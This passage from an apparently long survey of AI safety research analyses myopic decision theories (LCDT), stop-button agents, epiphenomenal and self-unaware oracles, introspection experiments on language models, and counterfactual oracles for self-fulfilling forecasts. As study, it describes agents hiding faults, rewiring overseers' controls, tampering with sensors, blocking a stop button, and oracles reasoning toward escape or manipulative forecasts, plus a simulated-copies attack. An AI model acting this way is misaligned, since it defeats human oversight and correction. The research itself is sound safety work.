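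An LCDT agent's usefulness also depends on which parts of its model are labelled as agents. It ignores a reward that a person hands out, but it can pursue one that a program computes from a sensor, such as a paperclip counter. If a cautious designer labelled that program as an agent, the LCDT agent would ignore its reward too, which would make the system useless.

Relying on a sensor is also risky because LCDT protects only agents. It does not stop the system from tampering with the sensor to raise the count, or from writing a huge number straight into the part of the computer that receives it. Holtman offers partial remedies. The designer can cap the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, which limits the total gain from tampering to some ceiling T. Alarms around the sensor and the computer can then trigger a penalty of 200 × T. A tampering plan with a 99% chance of escaping the alarms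 gains at most T but has an expected penalty of 2 × T, so its expected net loss is at least T. This works only if the agent's learned model represents the alarms accurately, which Holtman admits nobody can guarantee.

### Long projects

An LCDT agent can start a long project, such as the paperclip factory, if its prior leads it to expect that its later self will finish it. But this expectation doesn't depend on what the agent does now. Joe Collman gave the example of an agent that deletes itself to free disk space. Suppose the agent has built the first half of the factory, its prior gives a probability of 0.8 that its later self will complete it, a complete factory is worth 10 points, and the freed disk space is worth 0.1. Under LCDT, carrying on is valued at 8 and deletion at 8.1, so the agent deletes itself. Deletion is actually worth only 0.1, because no later self would remain to finish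 the factory.

Hubinger was not worried that the agent might delete itself, because it would also do so during training, where its developers could correct it. Collman doubted that they could ever finish correcting it. An LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm that affects its utility through other agents in return for a tiny gain by another route, so he expected it to behave unacceptably in almost any setting where it could hurt people by accident.

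Another commenter pointed out that thinking itself takes several steps, such as gathering background facts and then trying one approach after another. An agent that assumes in its prior that it will do nothing in the future has no reason to begin. If it instead assumes that it will go on thinking sensibly, it can make long-term plans again, which myopia was supposed to limit. LCDT's proponents accepted that this is a real difficulty for an agent that solves problems directly, but said that a simulator could still think things through.

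Researchers are still looking for ways to get long-range work out of short-sighted systems. *Recursive forecasting*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in April 2026, proposes a method for models that aim only to do well in ways people can check soon after the answer. Such a model may make little effort on a question about an event ten years away. The developers instead ask it what it will predict at the next step, say a year later, and reward it according to that later prediction. They use the real outcome only to reward the last step, and they must keep control of the reward signal until then.

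The short-sightedness in this proposal limits which rewards the model optimizes for, while LCDT limits which effects it counts. The two might work well together. A model that optimized for the whole chain of rewards could pick one number and repeat it every year, so that all but the last forecast matched perfectly. An LCDT forecaster would have no reason to do this, because it assumes it can't influence its later forecasts.

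### The burnt kite

Collman's main objection was that C may be incoherent as well as false. He imagined an LCDT agent standing next to a man with a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, but if the kite is burned he can only gesture. If the agent's prior probability of burning the kite is 10%, then C gives the man a 90% chance of having all three options and a 10% chance of being able only to gesture. These probabilities must stay the same even after the agent burns the kite, because in C the agent cannot influence the man's decision. In C, the kite is then almost certainly gone, but the man is probably still flying it.

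It is coherent to suppose that someone ignores your action when choosing among their options, since this is only a strange assumption about how they think. It is much harder to suppose that your action left the options themselves unchanged, because nearly everything anyone does alters what somebody else can do later, if only slightly. Collman concluded that, in any plausible causal model, an agent that influences no other agents must influence nothing at all. An LCDT agent therefore has to either believe that its actions do nothing or plan with a contradictory model.

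Hubinger was willing to accept the contradictory model because the agent learns with the accurate one. Defenders of LCDT added that simulating something does not require changing anyone's options.

Holtman agreed that C would be strange but pointed out that a causal model never crashes and always returns a score for each action. Here it would describe a man miming, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. He worried that the scores might be meaningless, particularly if the cut gave the learned parts of the model combinations of inputs that were absent from their training. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, and thinks his own designs are more coherent than LCDT because they change only the software running inside the agent's computer and leave the physical world as it is.

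Collman also noticed that the agent's choice can depend on how the causal diagram is drawn. Deletion looks useful if an arrow runs straight from "delete yourself" to "free memory", but the cut removes that benefit if the path runs through the memory that the agent's future self will take up. The two diagrams describe the same facts and would give the same answer without the cut. Collman considered passing every consequence of an action through a node for other agents' options, which would restore coherence but make the agent expect most of its actions to achieve almost nothing. He was unsure whether the incoherence causes practical problems or only offended his sense of logic.

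Planning with a deliberately false causal model probably causes trouble when the agent's utility depends on things that people also use and handle, as a household robot's would. The risk is much smaller for a simulator that only has to match an answer.

### Past records and simulated copies

An LCDT agent learns from accurate records, and it might use them to get around the cut in its causal model. In the fault-report example, the assistant might notice that assistants like itself did better when they hid faults, and hide the fault too, without considering its influence on anyone. The commenter who raised this objection compared it to taking one box in Newcomb's problem because the people who get the million take one box.

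The reply was that a true LCDT agent cannot reason this way. It may learn the correlation, but when it chooses, it treats its action as an intervention in a model with no link from that action to the human. This correctly describes the rule, but it is less reassuring about a neural network that has only learned to approximate the rule, because such a network might keep both ways of reasoning and use whichever earned more reward.

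A hostile party could also exploit the agent's uncertainty about where it is by running 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and rewarding each copy for the action the party wants the real agent to take. Suppose the assistant in the fault-report example cannot tell whether it is the original, and considers all 1,001 possibilities equally likely. Only the original can earn the point for honesty, so the assistant values honesty at about 0.001 points. If each copy gets more than 0.001 points for hiding the fault, the real assistant will hide it too.

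LCDT does not block this attack, because a few lines of code can check each copy's action and give the reward, and such simple code would not count as an agent. LCDT changes what the agent thinks it can affect without changing its beliefs about its own situation. The commenter who described the attack suggested giving the agent better prior beliefs, which ordinary training might happen to produce, or using another decision theory. Xu and Hubinger had already found a similar weakness in agents that do not know which episode they are in.

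### Whether the agent could still simulate HCH

LCDT's defenders often argued that the agent only has to simulate HCH, an imagined hierarchy of a person's copies consulting one another. Collman doubted that it could do even this. The simulation has to contain something that behaves like people, and something that behaves exactly like an agent would seem to be one. The LCDT agent assumes that adjusting one part of its simulation cannot affect these simulated people, so it misjudges what the adjustment will do.

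Hubinger called this a real concern. The agent would look for a way to simulate people without running any agents internally. He thought such a simulation would be safer if it worked, but might be impossible to do efficiently. The agent would have to break its own decision into smaller computations and determine which to label as agents. He noted that every theory based on causal decision theory (CDT) has trouble with this, and hoped that finite factored sets, a newer mathematical framework, would help.

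Collman replied that the agent could also create agents by accident, since a change that makes some component more useful might turn that component into an agent. He thought a system could not be completely indifferent to its influence on agents and also take care not to create them. Holtman's stop-button agent has a related problem. It might build a more capable helper, and it would have no reason to give the helper a stop button, because doing so would not earn any more reward in the planning model. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

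Another objection is that the model of HCH has to come from somewhere. If developers supply it, the LCDT agent only copies its answers, and the safety problem moves to whatever produced the model. If the agent has to learn the model itself, it may need to choose what to study, but LCDT gives it no reason to study because the benefit comes through its own later decisions. Holtman also worried that small errors in the model of one person would grow as the simulated copies consulted further copies. Collman thought the result might only be growing uncertainty, provided the model was not overconfident.

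Hubinger later cited LCDT in his broader plan for building safe AI, and Collman asked whether Hubinger had concluded that these problems were not serious. Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but he expected it to be too broken to do anything useful.

### Deception inside the planning model

Holtman argued that deception can sometimes be the best strategy even within C. In his example, a football-playing agent close to the goal must kick left or right. The goalkeeper has no time to watch the ball and must choose a side at the same moment. The agent is better at kicking left. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it always scores when the goalkeeper goes the wrong way, half the time when both go left, and a fifth of the time when both go right.

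Holtman reasoned that a sensible prior would have the agent kicking left most of the time. The goalkeeper in C would expect this and tend to go left, so the agent would do best by kicking right. If the goalkeeper goes left 80% of the time, a kick to the left scores with probability 0.6 and a kick to the right with probability 0.84. Holtman called this a form of deception.

Holtman withdrew part of the argument when another participant pointed out that the two players choose simultaneously. The kick does not cause the goalkeeper's choice, so there is no causal link to cut. C is then the same as B, and the prior plays no role. Holtman agreed that his point requires a series of kicks in which the goalkeeper learns from the earlier ones.

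In a repeated game, a CDT agent might kick left several times, even when right was the better choice, to teach the goalkeeper to go left before an important kick. An LCDT agent would never do this, because it assumes it cannot influence the goalkeeper. But if the goalkeeper already tends to go left, the LCDT agent treats this as fixed and kicks right. LCDT removes the motive to create a false expectation but not the motive to exploit one. Holtman conceded that he mostly uses the word "deception" for plans that do both. The other participant thought the kick was not deceptive at all, since it openly shows what the agent wants.

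Holtman proposed, as a safer option, calculating the goalkeeper's expectations from a random prior over the agent's kicks. If the goalkeeper in C goes left half the time, kicking left scores 75% of the time and kicking right 60%, so the agent always kicks left. A goalkeeper who knows this can always go left too, and the agent then scores only 50% of the time. If both sides played their best, the agent would score about 69% of the time.

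Collman found a gap in LCDT that matters more for human oversight. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wiring so that each button does what the other did. LCDT lets the agent count the benefit because it has changed an ordinary object, not the person's choice. In the fault-report example, the assistant could rewire the human's controls so that either choice allowed it to continue. It would value an honest report at 11 points with rewiring and 7.5 without, so it would rewire the controls unless doing so reduced its score by more than 3.5 points.

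The response was that overseers could catch the rewiring in training, because the agent does not expect to affect anyone's reaction and so would not bother to hide it. Collman accepted this for many cases, but noted that the agent has no reason to reveal the rewiring either. Once developers have corrected every case they notice, only the cases they miss will remain.

Holtman also finds indirect incentives in his own designs. The stop-button agent might discover that it can get more paperclips by threatening people, and that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. LCDT should do better here, since a threat works only by changing the victim's decision. In a planning model like the terminal agent's, the people have no working terminal, and in Holtman's earlier simulations they ended up physically attacking the agent. The agent then plans for a conflict created by the edit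 to its model, which can change its real behaviour in unexpected ways.

### False belief or restricted objective

LCDT can be described as a lie programmed into the agent, like making it believe that 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter argued that any agent able to build a causal model could use the same reasoning to see that the false model C has links missing. If so, a system that keeps learning might eventually restore them.

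Hubinger answered that the agent knows the causal links exist but ignores them when it chooses. To show that the agent would abandon LCDT, a critic would have to find a situation in which LCDT itself recommends the change, but under LCDT's rules, modifying the agent's decision procedure achieves nothing.

A similar view treats the cut causal link as part of the agent's objective. The agent seeks reward, but not through other agents, much as a person may want to be rich but refuse to steal. Learning more about how profitable theft is does not make the refusal a mistake.

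LCDT replaces the human's true response with a fixed distribution, Q. One can read Q as a false belief about the human or as the designer's chosen standard for scoring actions. The second reading would make LCDT resemble a path-specific objective. The agent makes the same choice either way. But if Q is a belief, evidence that the agent does influence the human counts against leaving that influence out of the model, whereas if Q is a scoring standard, it does not.

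Holtman considers the same dispute for his stop-button agent, where the objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see its safety devices as obstacles to its goal and remove them. He thinks this confuses the real agent with the agent in the planning model, since only the agent in the model has the goal of making paperclips. The real agent is perfectly rational under a reward function that gives 1 point for doing whatever its policy prescribes and nothing for anything else. This answers the charge of irrationality. But as Holtman says, the same construction makes any behaviour rational, so it gives no reason to expect a trained system to keep the restriction.

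Whether the system keeps the false model depends largely on how developers build it. If they write the planner by hand and edit the learned model before each decision, learning improves the agent's predictions without changing the edit. Most of Holtman's designs work this way. If developers instead train a single network and reward it for real results, the training works against the restriction. In the fault-report example, hiding the fault does earn more reward, so training favours any network that takes the human's reaction into account, perhaps by representing the human as something other than an agent. Developers could avoid this by rewarding the network only for choosing what the restricted planner would choose, but Holtman warns that this kind of training might take impractically long.

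## Oracles with no self in their world model, or with a self that has no effects

An LCDT agent can still plan to rewire a machine or tamper with a sensor. In two older proposals, the system doesn't model its influence on anything. The epiphenomenal oracle believes that its outputs have no effects, and the self-unaware oracle has no self-model. Either restriction would make a robot useless, but an oracle could still be useful because it only has to answer questions.

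The epiphenomenal oracle makes deliberate use of a known flaw in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

### AIXI and the anvil problem

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence. At each step the agent sends out an action and gets back an observation and a reward. It assumes only that some computer program generates these responses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule by which it chooses its action at step k when it plans ahead to step m. Each possible future gets a weight

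w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that turns the actions a_1 … a_m into the observations and rewards o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The agent then takes the action a_k that achieves

max over a_k, Σ over o_k r_k, …, max over a_m, Σ over o_m r_m, of (r_k + … + r_m) × w

Programs that contradict past observations drop out of the sum. Among the rest, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It calculates the average future reward for each action, assuming it will keep choosing well, and takes the action with the highest average.

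The actions enter this formula only as inputs to the programs, which compute what AIXI will see but not what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game through a controller and never has to wonder whether the game could alter their brain. AIXI can learn what happens to a metal box when an anvil lands on it, but it cannot express the hypothesis that the box contains the computation that chooses its actions.

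This is the anvil problem. *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted that AIXI and AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, will sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

Letting the agent observe its own hardware would not solve the problem. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, imagines giving AIXItl a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors. The agent could learn to predict the scanner's output, and even that a magnet held near a certain fuse slows its right arm. But it would still assume that its next choice will follow from its present memories, because the formula computes its choices that way whatever the scanner reports.

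Bensinger also considers training the agent to fear danger by punishing it more as it gets closer to a cliff. AIXI is very good at finding patterns, so it might notice that the punishments come only when a human hand is near the button. It would then have reason to test what happens at the edge when nobody is there. The programs could be allowed to halt, as a stand-in for death, but the formula gives more weight to shorter programs. A program with a special rule for stopping is longer than one that carries on, so AIXI would judge carrying on more likely.

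AIXI may already have something like a concept of death, though. Some of the programs it uses to model the world stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment and can only get rewards between −1 and 0 would therefore seek death. But AIXI still doesn't model itself as having a body. Bensinger remarks that a halting program describes the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world that continues without it. This concept of death also doesn't help with damage that leaves the agent running but changes how it reasons.

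Giving AIXI a place in its own model is hard. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct method, which uses the same programs to predict both the observations and the agent's own actions. They tested it on a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never converges on this rule. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments, and it is not known whether the agent would ever choose the problematic actions itself. AIXI therefore lacks a self-model by default and adding one takes new mathematics, whereas trained neural networks may have one by default.

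### The epiphenomenal oracle

AIXI's blind spot could be fatal for an agent that acts in the world, but SilentCal (2018), in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, suggested that it might be useful for an oracle. SilentCal, a forum writer, wanted to stop an oracle from escaping its box, meaning the restricted set of channels through which its developers let it affect the world, but warned that the idea was probably wrong.

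AIXI assumes its actions affect the world but not its own thinking. The epiphenomenal oracle is certain that its own actions affect neither. It can still work out causes and effects among things outside itself. It writes correct answers because writing them is one of its basic goals, like the point for honesty in the fault-report example.

The oracle has to be certain that it has no effects, not just confident. A Bayesian learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence, so if the oracle starts with zero probability on having effects, no amount of evidence can raise it.

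In SilentCal's scenario, the oracle wants to perform a calculation that would take too long on its hardware. It accidentally creates a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which performs the calculation and sends the result to the oracle's input. An ordinary agent would learn to do this again. The epiphenomenal oracle cannot attribute the result to its own actions, so it has to explain in some other way why the result arrived.

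A clever oracle would soon find the closest explanation it can accept, which is that the world contains a physical AI just like itself, and that this twin made the botnet. It might reach the same conclusion by watching the researchers work with a machine. It could then deduce what hardware the twin runs on and how the twin might break out. The twin would be just as certain that it has no effects, and the oracle would think the twin wrong about that.

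The twin is the oracle itself, so if the oracle decides to do whatever a physical AI should do to escape, it will escape. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the botnet's result is worth 10 points to the oracle and an escape attempt uses 1 point's worth of processor time. The oracle thinks only the twin's attempt can work. Trying therefore lowers the oracle's expected score by 1 whatever the twin does, from 10 to 9 if the twin tries and from 0 to −1 if it doesn't, so causal decision theory recommends doing nothing. The oracle would like the twin to try, but expects it to reason the same way, and neither attempts to escape.

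A superrational oracle would instead try, because it would compare the 9 points it gets if both try with the 0 it gets if neither does. SilentCal thought this unlikely, because in the literature, getting agents to cooperate without causal contact seemed harder than stopping them. But a few years later Xu and Hubinger worried that a capable agent might start reasoning this way, and SilentCal's design relies on the oracle not doing so.

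The argument against escape also assumes that the oracle can predict how its twin will reason, which is a problem if the oracle works like AIXI. AIXI's computations are harder than those of any environment among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside those hypotheses, so the usual proofs that AIXI learns well do not apply. The oracle could have only a rough idea of its twin. SilentCal appealed to reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let ideal agents model one another (the shared name is a coincidence), and to a result that agents using them follow causal decision theory. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI built on these devices, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

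Even if this works, it protects only against escape. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month, and a forecast of failure would start a run on the bank. The oracle believes that its own answer has no effect, but that customers will read the twin's. If the twin forecasts failure, the bank will fail, so failure is also the accurate answer for the oracle. Trying to escape has a downside for the oracle and no apparent benefit, whereas agreeing with the twin has no downside and makes its answer correct. SilentCal concluded that the oracle would settle on accurate predictions, including self-fulfilling ones, and would need a separate safeguard such as the scoring rule of the counterfactual oracle. That rule governs the answer but doesn't restrict how the oracle arrives at it.

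The design also rules out most current training methods. SilentCal thought it would suit an explicitly Bayesian system, but not one that tries things at random and repeats whatever gets results. Such a system would keep using the botnet even with no theory of why it worked. The same problem could return if the oracle built a helper program that learned by trial and error. A commenter objected that an escaped AI with a distorted view of the world might be especially dangerous. This worried SilentCal less than the helper program did, because an escaped AI with an accurate view would already be about as bad as possible.

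### The self-unaware oracle

Steve Byrnes proposed the other design in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he described as preliminary brainstorming. His system uses self-supervised learning, which means it learns by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. His examples included a future descendant of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The system builds a detailed model of the world in which nothing is labelled "me", "my knowledge" or "my actions". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, its model may include the fact, learned from news stories, that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but the model will not identify the system as that project.

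Such a system can't understand that a question is addressed to it, so simple interface software has to search its world model. To find a cure for cancer, the software might ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The output could describe a university scientist who combines two known therapies, and doctors could then try the combination. The software writes the answer to disk, but the world model does not represent this event.

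Byrnes expected the first question to be easier than later ones. Once the cure is famous, newspapers report on the oracle in Mexico, and their stories enter its training data. If someone then asks the oracle how Alzheimer's disease might be cured, it may answer that scientists in Mexico will get the treatment from their oracle. It has to predict what that oracle would say. It can do this only roughly, because a full simulation of itself would have to contain another, and so on without end. Byrnes suggested asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

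He claimed that a system with no idea that it exists would have no reason to manipulate people or preserve itself. Its answers could still be dangerous because of what they left out. The most probable scenario in which "cancer is cured" might involve a plague that kills everyone, or the output might omit a fatal side effect as an irrelevant detail. People would have to ask follow-up questions, but they could trust the system not to answer manipulatively.

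The drawback is that developers can't use reinforcement learning and a human has to carry out every plan. Byrnes thought that self-supervised learning alone could produce very capable systems. The system could even help improve itself if its developers asked about it in the third person, as if it were a machine somebody else had built.

A commenter suggested removing every trace of a system's influence from its data to keep it unaware of itself. Byrnes replied that a system needs two kinds of knowledge before it can steer the world. It must know about its own operations, for example that it has just written a 0 to a certain register or that it is thinking about turtles. It must also know the effects of those operations, for example that the programmers read the register and change their behaviour. With both, it can learn how its choices affect the world.

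Byrnes agreed with the commenter that removing all evidence of the system's effects would be extremely difficult, so he wanted to block knowledge of its operations instead. The commenter had worked for a company that anonymised customer data to the European Union's standard, and the company later found it could still narrow any record down to about three people. Traces of an oracle's influence on the world would be at least as hard to remove. Hiding the system's operations from its world model looked more like a computer security problem. Engineers might label some variables as facts about the world and others as facts about the system, then prove that the two never mix. Even so, a bug that made results depend on hardware timing could leak information between them.

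### Whether a good predictor would model itself

Byrnes originally thought that self-unawareness would be easy to get and wrote that any fixed computation from inputs to outputs would have it. He withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can be a fixed computation too. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a predictor, so a descendant of GPT-2, or a system modelled on the human brain, might well come to model itself.

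Byrnes answered with a deliberately unrealistic design. Engineers write down a vast collection of possible world models, none with a part labelled "me". A simple controller runs each model forward, checks its predictions against the data and raises or lowers its probability. After processing 100,000 years of video, the controller outputs the best model. The controller does the learning but has no insight, and the insight ends up in a model that the engineers built without a self. This would work if someone could list the models in advance. But a neural network's training searches through settings of its weights, and nobody knows which settings amount to a self-model.

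Later that year, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that we should expect self-unawareness by default. The Predict-O-Matic is a powerful prediction machine from a story by Demski. Maxwell observed that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. He expected this to remain true of more advanced algorithms, and offered the prize for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong.

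Hubinger disagreed, because machine learning favours simple models. If the data describe the Predict-O-Matic, the trained model has to contain both its own predictive machinery and a description of how the Predict-O-Matic predicts. These are nearly the same thing, and a simpler model would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell objected that the machinery is in the code, outside the data being compressed. Similarly, the compression program zip has no advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that in a network like GPT-2, training produces almost all of the predictive machinery, so a second copy would be wasteful.

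Maxwell accepted that the system might find itself unusually easy to predict, but not that it would recognise itself. Someone can assume that all staplers work alike without thinking they are all the same stapler. Maxwell and Hubinger did not reach agreement. Hubinger's argument gives a good reason to expect shared machinery, but a system could have that machinery and still not treat its next output as a way to change the world.

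Byrnes agreed with Hubinger that self-unawareness should not be treated as the default. He thought that any system with even a minimal sense of itself and a general ability to find patterns would eventually notice that its own thinking resembles other people's. He compared this to discovering gravity by noticing that planets and apples behave alike. He therefore wanted to keep the self out of the system from the start, and said that a reliable way to do this as systems became more capable would be a giant leap towards solving alignment.

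In another forum discussion of oracles, one participant argued that hard questions require self-modelling, because an oracle must learn new things to answer them, and to learn efficiently it must know what it knows and what it doesn't. The participant doubted that training could teach a system to think about the gaps in its knowledge without also teaching it that more computing power would help to fill them. The other side was less worried about oracles but had no training method to offer. In Byrnes's design, engineers would direct some of the learning by programming the system to pay more attention to certain subjects. That seems workable while the system is learning from a fixed body of data, but less so for a research problem where each step depends on the result of the last.

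Leaving the self out of the world model may also prevent less harm than Byrnes hoped. Bunthut, another participant in the Predict-O-Matic discussion, imagined a machine that has learned that a certain metal box, which is in fact the machine itself, makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. Suppose someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the owner protects them, which in turn depends on what the box predicts. To answer accurately, the machine works out which self-fulfilling figure would lead to the most paperclips, perhaps because a worried owner buys more paper, and gives that figure. It behaves like a schemer without identifying itself with the box. Byrnes had considered a version of this danger and thought it very unlikely, because the machine would need an oddly specific false belief about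 the box. Bunthut argued that once the machine holds the belief, its answers make the belief true.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, showed that a predictor can drift towards self-fulfilling answers even if it has no model of itself. In her example, whenever the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and whenever it predicts B, B always happens. The machine wrongly assumes that A has a fixed probability, and it predicts A at random, with a probability equal to its current estimate. If it predicts A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time, so its estimate falls, it predicts A less often, and in the end it always predicts B.

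Some of Byrnes's critics made the broader point that evolution preserves and spreads living things even though it has no model of itself. One commenter described a program whose only aim is to fill memory with zeros. By luck it gets through a gap in the operating system, then finds that flooding other computers with requests brings back more zeros, and after a long run of further luck it kills everyone. Byrnes conceded that a self-unaware system might repeat an action that had once turned out well, as bacteria do. But he thought the serious danger came from systems that search for a plan through real-world causes and effects before they act, and that such a search requires knowing how their computations relate to the world. The commenter's story depends on a great deal of luck, but people could do some of the selecting if they kept running the oracles whose answers happened to please them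 and shut down the rest.

### Self-knowledge in trained language models

In 2019 Maxwell wrote that he knew of no machine-learning algorithm that had developed introspection on its own. Researchers have since tested language models for a form of introspection by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and checking whether the model detects it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a control text to get a pattern for "all caps". They told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" into it, and they added the pattern to its activity in some trials but not in the control trials. Some models could sometimes tell which trials contained an injection and name the concept. These models reported the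 injection before it had changed their written output enough to reveal the concept, so they were not inferring it from their own words. The researchers could confirm only parts of these reports, and a model may invent the rest.

The effect depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. When asked afterwards, the model reported an injection in only 0.3% of cases. When the researchers had it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification of nine equally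 common concepts would give about 3.17.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a clear signal of the injection inside the model even when it denied noticing anything. They read off what the model would have said at each layer of the network, and saw the signal weaken in the final layers. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. Developers of a self-unaware oracle could not rely on asking it whether it knew about itself, and would have to examine its internal activity under many prompts. They could not rely on its normal behaviour either, because reading one document was enough to bring out an ability that had been almost invisible, and an oracle trained on the whole internet would read many documents about AI introspection.

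These experiments test almost exactly the knowledge that Byrnes wanted to keep out. His example was a system that knows it is thinking about turtles, and an injected concept is a similar thought. Any model trained on ordinary text also has plenty of the other knowledge on his list, because the text describes how people react to what AI systems write. The tests do not show that the models combine these two kinds of knowledge and use their outputs to get a result. Even under a favourable prompt, the model detected only 39.9% of the injections.

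The tested models also had more help than Byrnes's oracle would have. In the prompt used in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the speaker claims to study language models "like you" and to be able to inject thoughts into the model's mind, then asks whether it detects one. To answer, the model has to connect the word "you" with its own activity. Assistants get a lot of practice at answering to "you", but a pure predictor that only continues other people's documents might not make this connection. It would be more worrying if such a predictor worked out, unprompted, that it was an AI system being tested.

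SilentCal's epiphenomenal oracle is supposed to have a self-model, so it can notice its own thoughts without violating the design. But a model that correctly reports an injected thought is treating its own processing as something people can change from outside. AIXI cannot represent that possibility, and the epiphenomenal oracle has to assume that its hardware works exactly as designed. To build either oracle from a language model, developers would first have to remove knowledge that the model already has.

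## Oracles scored only on answers that nobody reads

Unlike the epiphenomenal oracle, a counterfactual oracle can have a world model in which people act on what it writes, because its designers change only how they score it. The proposal deals with the problem that people respond to forecasts, even those of a perfectly informed forecaster, and so change the events being forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

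In an invented example, a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run this month. If nobody reads a forecast, the probability is 0.10. If the paper prints a forecast q, some depositors react to it, and the probability becomes

P(run) = 0.05 + 0.9q

If the paper prints a forecast of q, the risk of a run becomes 0.05 + 0.9q. Printing 0 reassures people and lowers the risk to 0.05. Printing 0.10, which was correct until the paper came out, raises it to 0.14, and printing 0.14 raises it to 0.176. The only forecast that is still right after people have read it is 0.5, the solution to q = 0.05 + 0.9q, but printing it makes a run five times as likely as it would be if the paper printed nothing.

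Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a lender that judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A forecast that stays correct after publication is a fixed point. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the idea to an old dispute about whether anyone can publicly predict social events. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a correct public prediction exists if the public's reaction changes continuously with the forecast.

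Developers can arrive at a fixed point without aiming for it. If they correct the bank forecast after each publication, it rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and then to 0.176, with each correction closing a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5. After twenty corrections, it is about 0.45. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a fixed point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model does. They call this point performatively stable, because the model is then the best one for the data that its own use produces.

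Later work has looked for other ways to reach stability. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor is close to stable if it satisfies a version of multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average across many overlapping groups. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to a mixture of several models. Researchers in this field usually count a stable forecast as a success, but it would be a disaster for the bank, so safety researchers also ask what effect the forecast has.

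There is some direct evidence that people adapt to AI predictions about them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task over five rounds and saw after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its method never changed, because the participants' behaviour moved towards the predictions. Anyone looking only at the AI's record would have thought it was improving. This was a simple laboratory task, so it is weak evidence of how strongly depositors would react to a newspaper.

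An oracle that chooses its forecast to get the best expected score may not report a fixed point at all. If the newspaper scores the bank forecast by squared error after printing it, the expected error is

0.05 + 0.8q − 0.8q²

The honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected squared error, 0.25, and forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest, 0.05. The oracle therefore has as much reason to announce that a run is certain, which would make one 95% likely, as to announce that the bank is safe.

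The bank is an extreme case of a general result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as a distance between probability distributions. For yes-or-no questions, a specially built scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. But the rule must make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even with such a rule, the bank's oracle would only move from announcing 0 or 1 to announcing 0.5.

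### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually get it released. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer removes its motive for giving that answer, but it then has no motive to give a useful answer either. The counterfactual oracle restores this motive by the following procedure:

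1. Someone asks about a quantity F that will become known later. For the bank, F is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The oracle writes an answer o.
2. A random device triggers an erasure event E with some small probability, say 1%.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
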